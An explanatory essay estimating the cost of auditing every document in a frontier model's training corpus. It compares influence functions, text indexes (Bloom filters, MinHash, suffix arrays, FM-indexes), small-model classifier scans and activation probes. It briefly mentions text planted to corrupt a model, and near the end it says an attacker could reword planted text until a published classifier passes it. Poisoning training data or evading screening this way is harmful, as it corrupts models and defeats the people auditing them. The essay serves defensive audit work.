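# Can auditing the whole training corpus of a frontier AI model become affordable?

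## What a whole-corpus audit is and what its cost is measured against

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, the training corpus, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Much of the model's knowledge and behaviour comes from that corpus, so developers and outside auditors want to know what it contains and which parts led to a given behaviour. Auditors may be looking for copyrighted books or for text planted to corrupt the model. A whole-corpus audit examines every document used in training, rather than a sample.

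Covering every document matters because many of the things auditors look for are rare. If someone has planted 100 documents in a corpus of 20 billion, a random 1% sample, which is 200 million documents, has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A sample is enough for measuring common things. For example, 10,000 random documents are enough to estimate what fraction of a corpus is computer code to within about one percentage point.

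### The corpus and its stages

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recent corpora contain trillions of them. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 trained on roughly 16.4 trillion tokens and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on about 14.8 trillion. Both are now old models.

Training happens in stages, and each stage has its own text. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text with a lot of mathematics and programming. The model then trains on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. Fine-tuning follows, first on example answers and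 then on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The boundaries between training stages vary by developer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says mid-training typically takes 100 to 500 billion tokens, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion for one open model family, after 8 trillion of pretraining. The same paper puts post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, which is under 1% of the total. An audit that skipped post-training would still cover nearly all the tokens, but it would miss the text that most directly teaches the model how to answer people.

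An audit of "every document" has to cover the mix the model is trained on, including repeats, rather than the pool of text that developers collect. A mix can leave out some documents from the pool and repeat others. Olmo 3's pretraining mix, for example, has 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. Documents can also repeat across training stages. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 12 trillion training tokens whose developers filtered the pretraining corpus a second time at a stricter threshold and trained on the surviving part again.

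Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the dataset holds prompts, and the model writes the responses during training. A later audit cannot recover those responses unless the developer logged them. This stage can also use a substantial amount of compute. Ettinger and colleagues extended one reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 processors, using more than a tenth of the processor time of the model's main pretraining run.

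### Five questions about a corpus

People who audit a corpus may want to know quite different things about it:

- *Presence*: is this text in the corpus?
- *Absence*: is there nothing of this kind anywhere in the corpus?
- *Contribution*: which documents pushed the model towards this output?
- *Removal*: would the behaviour go away if developers took these documents out and trained again?
- *Share*: how much of the corpus came from this source?

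Someone with only the text can study presence, absence and share, but studying contribution and removal also involves the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence from contribution, because a source can support an answer without having shaped it. The two are easy to confuse because a document that states a fact looks like the reason the model can state it.

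They also distinguish between giving a document slightly more weight and deleting it, and say that an estimate of one effect does not justify conclusions about the other. They describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues scored documents by their influence on a small model's toxic output. Removing the documents that scored as most responsible had a fairly small effect. Deleting the top-scoring 10% cut toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half of the documents cut it by 33% but damaged the model's general ability.

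European law already requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The summary gives a rough indication of how much of the corpus came from different sources. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it covers all stages from pre-training to post-training and includes the top 10% of scraped domain names, ranked by how much content came from each. This is useful to a large publisher but doesn't establish whether a particular book is in the corpus.

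### What training costs

The natural comparison for the cost of an audit is the cost of the training run. A developer that has paid for training can probably afford an audit at 1% of that price, but will consider carefully whether to pay for one that costs as much as the training did.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about two operations per parameter per token. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards from the prediction error to find how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much work again, because it has to compute derivatives for the parameters and also for the signals passing between layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the pieces together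 into a rule that is still in use:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The forward pass is a third of the total. The rule leaves out attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the model processes longer stretches of text at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated that attention typically took less than 10% of the compute for the models it covered. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 7% for a model that passes 10,000 numbers per token between layers and processes 8,192 tokens at a time, so leaving attention out is acceptable here. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the parameters are used for any given token, the rule applies only to those parameters.

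Since developers of frontier models seldom publish their corpora, it helps to have an invented model to calculate with. The reference model has 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens in 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Its training cost is

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

of which the forward pass accounts for 4 × 10^24. This puts it just over the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, a threshold that the law firm Paul, Weiss describes. By the standards of 2026 it is not especially large. Kimi K3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

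Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100 processor, or about 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second by the rule above. At that rate, the reference model would need about 8.9 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly $18 million at the $2 per hour they assume. The actual cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments, and crashes and other interruptions, which seem to have added about a quarter to Olmo 3's pretraining time.

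The same arithmetic gives the compute needed for any method in which a model reads the corpus. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) uses it to estimate the compute for turning a text collection into a searchable store, which takes one forward pass over every token. A model with one billion parameters could read all 20 trillion tokens in 4 × 10^22 operations, about 0.3% of the reference model's training compute. Measuring contribution takes much more compute because it requires backward passes through the large model.

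### The influence function

A document's gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would lower the model's error on that document. It has one entry per parameter, or 100 billion for the reference model. Ordinary training combines gradients over a large batch (8 million tokens for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model), uses the result to adjust the parameters slightly, and then discards it, keeping no record of each document's gradient.

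The most direct way to measure contribution would be to remove a document, train again, and compare the two models. Nobody can do that 20 billion times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into machine learning a shortcut from statistics that estimates the effect of giving one document slightly more or less weight, without retraining:

influence = g_query · (curvature + damping)^-1 · g_document

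Here g_document is the gradient of the training document, the direction in which training on it moves the parameters. The gradient for the behaviour under investigation, g_query, is the direction that would make a particular answer more probable. If the two directions are similar, giving the document more weight in training should make that answer more likely.

Simple agreement is misleading, though, because the rest of the corpus also constrains the parameters. The curvature matrix measures how strongly, and Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. One more document can change a parameter a lot if few others constrain it, but barely changes it if many do.

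An example with two parameters shows the effect. The curvature is 100 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the damping is 1, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (1, 1) and document B has gradient (3, 0). Ranked by dot product with the query gradient, B comes first, with 3 to A's 2. The influence function instead gives A a score of 1/101 + 1/2, or about 0.51, and B only 3/101, or about 0.03. B scores low because its gradient acts only on the first parameter, which the rest of the corpus already constrains tightly.

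Damping is needed because the original derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting, with the error rising in every direction away from it. This is false for large models. Developers stop training well before that point, and in many directions the error is nearly flat. A flat direction has zero curvature, so inverting the curvature matrix would mean dividing by zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a form of the matrix that never goes negative and adding a small constant to it. These changes alter what the resulting number means. It now approximates what happens when the model fits the document a little better while a penalty holds its outputs and parameters near their present values. As the paper acknowledges, this is a more local change than retraining from scratch without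 the document.

### Why the naive method fails

Computing the formula exactly is infeasible at this scale. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes 10^22 entries for the reference model. By Koh and Liang's operation count, inverting it takes on the order of 10^33 operations, about 80 million times as many as training takes. This turns out to be the easier problem. Grosse and colleagues avoided the full inversion with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and needs fitting only once per model, and ran it on a model with 52 billion parameters.

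The document gradients are harder to avoid. In half precision, which uses two bytes per number, one gradient of the reference model takes 200 gigabytes. Gradients for 20 billion documents would take 4 × 10^21 bytes, or 4 billion terabytes. The corpus itself, at four bytes per token, fits in 80 terabytes. A cluster that could read 10 terabytes per second would take nearly 13 years to read the stored gradients once.

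Storing full gradients is partly redundant, because a layer's gradient for one document can be computed exactly from the signals that entered the layer and the error signals that came back to it (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *dattri-LLM*). For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs and a document of 1,000 tokens, storing the two sets of signals takes 20 million numbers, while the full gradient takes 100 million. This fivefold reduction still leaves close to 10^21 bytes, so practical methods have to compress further and accept some error.

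The alternative is to store nothing and recompute the gradients. Grosse and colleagues point out that this would have to happen "separately for each query". Each pass over the corpus costs about as much as training did, so putting a hundred questions to the reference model one at a time would cost around $1.8 billion. They reduce this cost by compressing the query gradients, so that hundreds of them fit in memory and share a single pass. This helps a good deal if the auditor can write down every question in advance. In an audit, though, one answer usually suggests the next question, and each new round of questions requires another pass.

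### Building, storing and querying

Any method therefore has three separate bills. Building an index is a one-time job: going through the corpus and computing whatever the method needs to keep, whether a table of phrases or a compressed gradient for each document. Storing the index costs money for as long as anyone wants to use it. Querying costs something each time. The total for a given number of queries is

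building + storage + (number of queries × cost per query)

and a method can look cheap or ruinous depending on which of these its developers report.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared methods on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and their figures show a trade-off between storage and time. EK-FAC kept only 2.1 gibibytes of curvature statistics, but it had to recompute the training gradients and took 20 hours over a batch of 487 queries. A method that stored compressed gradients answered the same batch in three and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent loading data, but needed 575 gibibytes of storage. An auditor with one batch of questions might well prefer EK-FAC, but for an auditor with a new batch every day, the time saved would soon justify building and storing the index of gradients.

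Li and colleagues' method cuts storage and query time much further. The computation needed to build the index is largely unchanged, since it still requires a gradient pass over the whole corpus. For the reference model, with no shortcuts, that pass takes another 1.2 × 10^25 operations before the first query. Liu and colleagues' software can capture gradients as an ordinary training run computes them, which would avoid some of this computation. But those gradients come from a model that is still changing, and the influence function in its usual form requires all the gradients to come from the finished model.

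## Searching and fingerprinting the text

Searching the corpus for strings is cheap because it requires no gradients or forward passes, and its error guarantees are unusually clear. But those guarantees cover strings, not the content that auditors usually care about.

The simplest search reads everything once and looks for a pattern. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, did this for every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company found 221,303 credentials that still worked. The scan covered about 95 times as much data as the reference model's text. Credentials suit this method because they follow recognisable formats, and the company could check whether each one was live. But searching for a new pattern requires reading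 everything again. The structures below take one pass to build and make later searches fast.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of strings. It starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add a string, a program runs it through k hash functions, each of which turns the string into an effectively random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, the program computes its k positions again. If any of those bits is 0, nobody ever added the string. If they are all 1, the string is probably in the set, but other strings may happen to have set the same bits. After n strings, the chance of a false match for an absent string is about

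(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with 14 bits per string and ten hash functions has a false-positive rate of 0.12%. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a filter with roughly that error rate for the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of training text. The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the text's size.

To save space, they cut each document into consecutive tiles of 50 characters and stored only the tiles. A search then checks every 50-character window of the passage, because a tile could start anywhere. The filter guarantees no false negatives only for copied passages of at least 99 characters, which must contain a whole tile. A shorter passage can straddle two tiles, and the filter then wrongly reports that it is absent. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched a public code corpus for single-line software bugs. To reach that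 minimum, they padded each short line to 99 characters with the code around it, so a copy of the line in different surroundings may not match.

The reference model's 80 terabytes of text would make 1.6 trillion tiles and need a 2.8-terabyte filter. A 99-character passage has 50 windows, each with a 0.1% chance of a false match, so an absent passage has about a 5% chance of matching somewhere. Longer passages are easier to judge reliably, because real matches come in chains exactly 50 characters apart and false ones rarely do. A lower error rate takes more memory and time. *FLUX* (2026), which used a Bloom filter to remove duplicates from web text, reports little benefit from lowering it. The program kept the same 944 gigabytes at error rates of one in a thousand and one in a million, but took 42 minutes at the higher rate and 54 at the lower.

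A Bloom filter can't show which document a match came from or how many copies there are. But a developer could publish one without publishing the corpus. Outsiders would have to trust that it covered the whole corpus.

### MinHash

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap when they aren't identical. A program treats each document as a set of short overlapping sequences of, say, five characters. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of sequences the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives the example of {a, b, c, d} and {b, c, d, e, f}, which share three elements out of six, so J is 1/2.

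Instead of comparing the full sets, MinHash applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Two documents have the same smallest value when the sequence that produces it, out of all those in either document, is one they share. The probability of this is J. Repeating the procedure with k hash functions and counting how often the smallest values agree gives an estimate of J, with a standard error of

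√(J(1 − J)/k)

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline for multilingual training data that uses 112 hash functions and treats documents as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity is above 0.8. For a pair whose true similarity is 0.8, the standard error is 0.038, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.73 and 0.87.

Checking every pair is infeasible, since 20 billion documents make 2 × 10^20 pairs. The pipeline therefore groups the 112 values into 14 bands of eight and compares two documents only if all eight values match in at least one band. For documents with similarity J, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − J^8)^14, which is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.9, 92% for 0.8 and 5% for 0.5. Some pipelines then add a more exact check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using MinHash to pick out candidate pairs and then counting the insertions, deletions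 and substitutions that separate them.

This works for copies of whole documents but not for excerpts. If a 100-token poem appears inside a 1,000-token web page, the poem and the page share only about a tenth of their sequences, and the pipeline above has about a one in seven million chance of comparing them.

MinHash takes little computation. *SEDD* (2025) reports running it over 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 older V100 processors. At that rate, the reference model's corpus would take 1,600 processor-hours, compared with 8.9 million hours on newer processors for training. The 112 MinHash values for each document, at four bytes each, would fill 9 terabytes.

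### Suffix arrays and the FM-index

A suffix array allows exact searches for strings of any length, with counts and locations. Take the text "to be or not to be". It has six suffixes, one starting at each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

The suffix array is the list of their starting positions in this order: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Every occurrence of a phrase is the start of some suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. Both occurrences of "to be" are at the bottom of the list. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 44 steps for 20 trillion tokens. The number of adjacent matches is the number of times the phrase occurs. Infini-gram, a search engine from 2024 that several of the systems below use, works this way with tokens in place of words.

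The drawback is size, because each position in the text needs its own pointer. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size with an FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes. An FM-index lists what comes immediately before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. For the example above, the list is "to, to, or, be, not", followed by a marker for the start of the text. To count "to be", the program takes the suffixes that begin with "be", which are the first two, and checks how many have "to" before them. It counts longer phrases the same way, working one step at a time from the end of the phrase to the beginning.

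A program can rebuild the whole text from this list, so the text needn't be stored separately, and the list compresses well. Xu and colleagues apply the method to individual bytes and keep only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, recomputing the others when a search needs them. Their indexes cover 45.6 terabytes of text and take up 20.1 terabytes, or 0.44 times the size of the text. Searches are slower because the program has to decompress the data as it goes.

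For the reference model's 80 terabytes of text, a suffix array over bytes would need a five-byte pointer for every byte, or 400 terabytes in addition to the text. Indexing tokens takes less space because there are only 20 trillion of them. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) measured an infini-gram index at 9.9 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 bytes per token. At that rate, the reference model's corpus would need 144 terabytes. An FM-index would need 35 terabytes and take about 87 days to build on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or less than a day on 130 such machines. If each machine costs $10 an hour, building the index would cost about $21,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training.

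### How OLMoTrace finds matches

OLMoTrace, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's Olmo 2 models and highlights the parts that appear word for word in the model's training data. It uses infini-gram indexes covering 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

An answer of several hundred tokens contains tens of thousands of possible spans, and looking each one up would be slow. OLMoTrace needs only one main search per starting position. Suppose the corpus is "to be or not to be" and the model's answer is "not to be outdone". Starting from the first word, the program searches for the entire answer. The corpus doesn't contain it, so the search ends where it would belong in the sorted list of suffixes, between "not to be" and "or not to be". One of these two neighbours must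 have the longest matching beginning, because sorting puts similar beginnings together. The longest match is "not to be", which shares its three words with the answer, while "or not to be" differs from the first word.

The program does the same from each later word, in parallel, and finds "to be", then "be", then nothing. It then checks the matches from left to right and drops any that end no later than an earlier one, since they lie inside it, which leaves only "not to be". The real system also rejects spans that run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.

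Disk reads take up most of the time. Each lookup is a binary search of about 40 steps with two disk reads per step, and the index is split into 12 pieces, so every token of the answer needs about 960 reads. On solid-state disks that allow 80,000 reads per second, answers averaging 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds.

OLMoTrace displays only some of the matches it finds. It keeps about one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long spans with rare words, and retrieves at most ten documents per span, which it sorts by BM25, a standard keyword score. This suits a curious reader, but an auditor who wants every match should query the index directly.

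### Searching for variants

Other systems can find inexact matches. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) used Elasticsearch, an off-the-shelf search engine, on training data for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. The engine ignores differences in capitalization and accents and can allow extra words inside a phrase. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens. The index was 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of the data, depending mostly on the language. The whole project, including test runs, used less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Apertus.

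SoftMatcha 2 also matches words with similar meanings. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. For the query "olympics gold medal", it collects words similar to "olympics" and discards any that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", discards the pairs that don't occur, and continues to the end of the query. Real text contains few of the possible combinations, so the number of candidates stays manageable.

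Yoneda and colleagues ran soft matching on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens. The string "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times there, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. They also searched for 2,564 questions from tests of AI models. Exact matching flagged 338 as present in the corpus, and soft matching flagged another 36. After reading those 36, they judged 29 to be genuine. The method compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

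*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) keeps infini-gram's exact index and uses a language model to suggest related search terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". On a test collection where the relevant documents were known, the best model's suggestions matched 85% of them on average, compared with 70% for the query's key terms alone. For the hardest tenth of queries, they matched 45%. These broad searches also returned 3.8 million documents per query, of which a couple of hundred were relevant. The working system therefore limits how many matches it retrieves and ranks them by meaning. Its top 1,000 results contained 39% of the relevant documents.

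In another test, on the index of Olmo 2's training data, InfiniSearch found more relevant documents than OLMoTrace had. The paper puts that index at 22.4 terabytes, but gives about the same figure for the data itself. InfiniSearch is slow, though. The first stage of a search took a median of 33 seconds even on a much smaller index of 33 billion tokens.

The table compares the storage and speed of the main structures. Its last column scales each index up to the reference model's corpus.

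| Index | Measured by | Size | Time to build | Time per search | Size for reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | Marone and Van Durme | 27 GB for 825 GiB of text | 12 hours | milliseconds | 2.8 TB |
| FM-index | Xu and colleagues | 20.1 TB for 45.6 TB of text | 50 machine-days | under 0.4 s (10 characters) to 25 s (1,000 characters) | 35 TB |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | Yoneda and colleagues | 9.9 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens | 61 hours | 0.01 s | 144 TB |
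| SoftMatcha 2 | Yoneda and colleagues | 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens, with text | 54 hours | 0.3 s | 314 TB |

### What an exact count guarantees

If a suffix array or FM-index returns a count of 12 for a string, the string occurs exactly 12 times in the indexed text, with no sampling error or false positives. However, 12 is only a minimum for how often the model saw the content.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) uses infini-gram indexes of the training data for two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, to count exact matches of sentences from six classic novels. A curly quotation mark or a moved line break makes a different string, so the count can miss reprints of the same sentence. Longer passages have more places to differ, and a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero matches even though both corpora contain many copies of the novels. Nik Khah settled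 on sentences of 10 to 16 words.

A search that finds no matches needs checking, because an index also returns nothing when it is offline or the query is malformed. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the corpus and rejected the batch if that search found no matches. The index must also cover the whole corpus. The OLMo-2 index omits the final stage of pretraining, so finding no matches in it doesn't rule out a copy in that stage.

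Paraphrases are a bigger problem for text search than differences in punctuation. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that set the same task as a programming test question, but in different words or code. They found at least one match for every question in the MBPP test and for 76% of the questions in the CodeForces test. They then applied the text filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the matching items, and a combination of MinHash and shared 13-word sequences caught at most 0.09%. Translations are even harder to find because they may share no words with the original.

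Word searches can also overcount. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found nearly 3 million English documents that mention at least one of 17 substances connected with chemical weapons and explosives. But the substances included common chemicals like glycerine and nitric acid, and most mentions of such chemicals have nothing to do with weapons.

### Why a match does not show a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves caused the model's answer. Often the documents aren't about the same subject as the answer. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top documents for 98 conversations to be relevant. In an example from Ruckdeschel and colleagues, an Olmo 2 model wrote that vicarious trauma can "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety", and one of the matches was a document about nicotine and caffeine. The phrase is common enough that the model could have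 learned it from many different documents.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. To test directly whether the copies in the training data caused these completions, they deleted every exact copy and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers found near-copies that the exact filter had missed for every such passage they investigated. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the figure to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

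Nik Khah's study suggests that a few extra copies of a sentence also make little difference to how well a model predicts it. The two training corpora contain the same sentences in different numbers, so Nik Khah could check whether the model trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between extra copies and difficulty of prediction was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters. That is in the expected direction, but it means copies explain less than 1% of the variation. The effect was no larger at 13 billion parameters, where it was not statistically significant. Sentences with more than about a thousand copies were easier to recognise as training text, but they were famous lines, and Nik Khah couldn't separate the effect of the copies from that of whatever else makes a line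 famous. Much larger models may behave differently, since they memorise more.

A text search can also miss the cause of a model's output. In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a newspaper article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of the original tokens. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce its target text word for word, although a search of the fine-tuning data for any sizeable excerpt would have found nothing.

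## Scanning every document with a small model or an activation probe

Text search misses paraphrases and translations because it compares strings. A language model can often recognise that two passages cover the same subject even if they share no words, so an auditor can have a small model read the whole corpus and label each document. This takes one forward pass and no gradients. A forward pass costs a third as much as training a model of the same size, so the scan's share of training compute is

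scanner's parameters / (3 × trained model's parameters)

regardless of the size of the corpus. A 1-billion-parameter scanner costs a third of one percent of training for the reference model, but a third as much as training for a 1-billion-parameter model. Scanning therefore gets relatively cheaper as models grow, as long as a small scanner is good enough for the job.

### Labelling documents

FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, set the pattern for this kind of scan. Its developers had a large model, Llama 3 70B, score a sample of pages for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it over every page and kept those above a threshold. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) object that a single score mixes several qualities together, and that FineWeb-Edu's favoured history and science over entertainment and travel. Newer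 scanners instead give each document many labels.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a scan of about the size the reference model would need. The company Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and nine other categories. It used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model labelled 1.4 documents per second on each processor, so using it for the whole job would have taken 4.7 million processor-hours, more than half of what the reference model needs for training. The small model labelled 70 per second. Its size alone made it only 3.6 times as fast as the larger model, given the same instructions and style of answer. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, because a model writes its answer one token at a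 time.

The job took about 90,000 processor-hours on AMD MI300X processors. At two operations per parameter per token, it needed 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the reference model's training compute. Its share of processor-hours is higher, about 1%, because each processor did a fifth as many operations per second as the ones that trained Olmo 3. In a test, a variant that outputs labels directly, without writing text, was 2.7 times as fast.

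Idahl and colleagues offer three models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, that label 18 properties, including unsafe content and personal information. The largest takes 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one H100 processor. It labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 older A100 processors. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that labelling a complete collection of German academic web documents with the same model took about 2,000 H100-hours.

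Most documents may not need a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to remove text related to biological weapons from 550 billion training tokens. They first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and skipped further screening. The rest went to a classifier with about 0.4 billion parameters. The whole pipeline used 0.83% as many operations as training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. About 70% of that went into preparing the classifier, mostly by having larger models write and label examples, and this part wouldn't grow with the corpus. Scaled up to the reference model's corpus, the scan itself would take about 0.02% of training compute.

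Operation counts can understate the computing that filtering requires, though. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. One likely reason for the understatement is that the operation count leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary CPUs.

The table scales the published processor-hours up to the reference model's corpus and compares them with the 8.9 million hours needed for training. It treats the MI300X and the H100 as equivalent, which is only roughly right.

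| Scan | Scanner's parameters | Published figure | Hours for reference corpus | Share of training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 0.5 billion | 90,000 hours for 23.6 billion documents | 76,000 | 0.9% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.4 billion, after keyword search | 2,880 hours for 550 billion tokens | 105,000 | 1.2% |
| Idahl and colleagues, smallest model | 0.6 billion | 7.0 hours per million documents | 140,000 | 1.6% |
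| Idahl and colleagues, largest model | 4 billion | 10.3 hours per million documents | 206,000 | 2.3% |

At $2 per hour, these scans would cost between about $150,000 and $410,000.

### How far the error rates apply

An index of the text gives exact counts, but a classifier makes errors, and their rates are estimated on a test set. The usual measures are recall, the share of relevant documents it flags, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

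O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision on their test set. Precision would be lower in a real corpus, because over a third of the test documents were relevant and very few web pages are. Recall may also be lower, because nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. They warn that a classifier trained on these examples could struggle to recognise the same knowledge in a news article or an exam question. To add variety, they had a model rewrite papers in these forms, but a rewritten paper may still not look much like a real exam.

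Anthropic scanned a pretraining corpus for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several scanners on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Anthropic instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. When Sonnet was added as a second stage, the filtering stopped working, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test.

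Another difficulty is that the "correct" labels often come from a larger model. Essential AI measured how well its scanner agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a random sample, the average was 0.71, close to the 0.74 of the model it learned from. But for one category, errors in extracting text from web pages, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Subject labels were much more reliable: selecting documents labelled as mathematics retrieved 97.6% of the pages from a hand-picked list of mathematics sites while keeping 0.5% of the corpus.

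An auditor can also check a scanner on the corpus itself, by reading a random sample of the flagged documents to estimate what share are false alarms. Missed documents are harder to count when they are rare. If 10,000 random unflagged documents contain no misses, the true rate could still be 0.03%, which is 6 million documents out of 20 billion. Deliberately planted text is even harder to catch, because an attacker could run it through a published classifier and reword it until it passed.

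### Activation probes

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. Researchers have found that many traits, such as flattery or malice, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. A simple way to find the direction is to collect passages that show the trait and passages that don't, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first.

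Suppose a layer has only two activations, and their averages are (4, 1) for flattering passages and (1, 2) for ordinary ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, −1). A document's score is the dot product of this direction with the document's average activations, so a document averaging (3, 1) scores 8 and one averaging (1, 3) scores 0. Training a linear classifier on labelled activations also gives a direction, and a direction found by either method is a probe.

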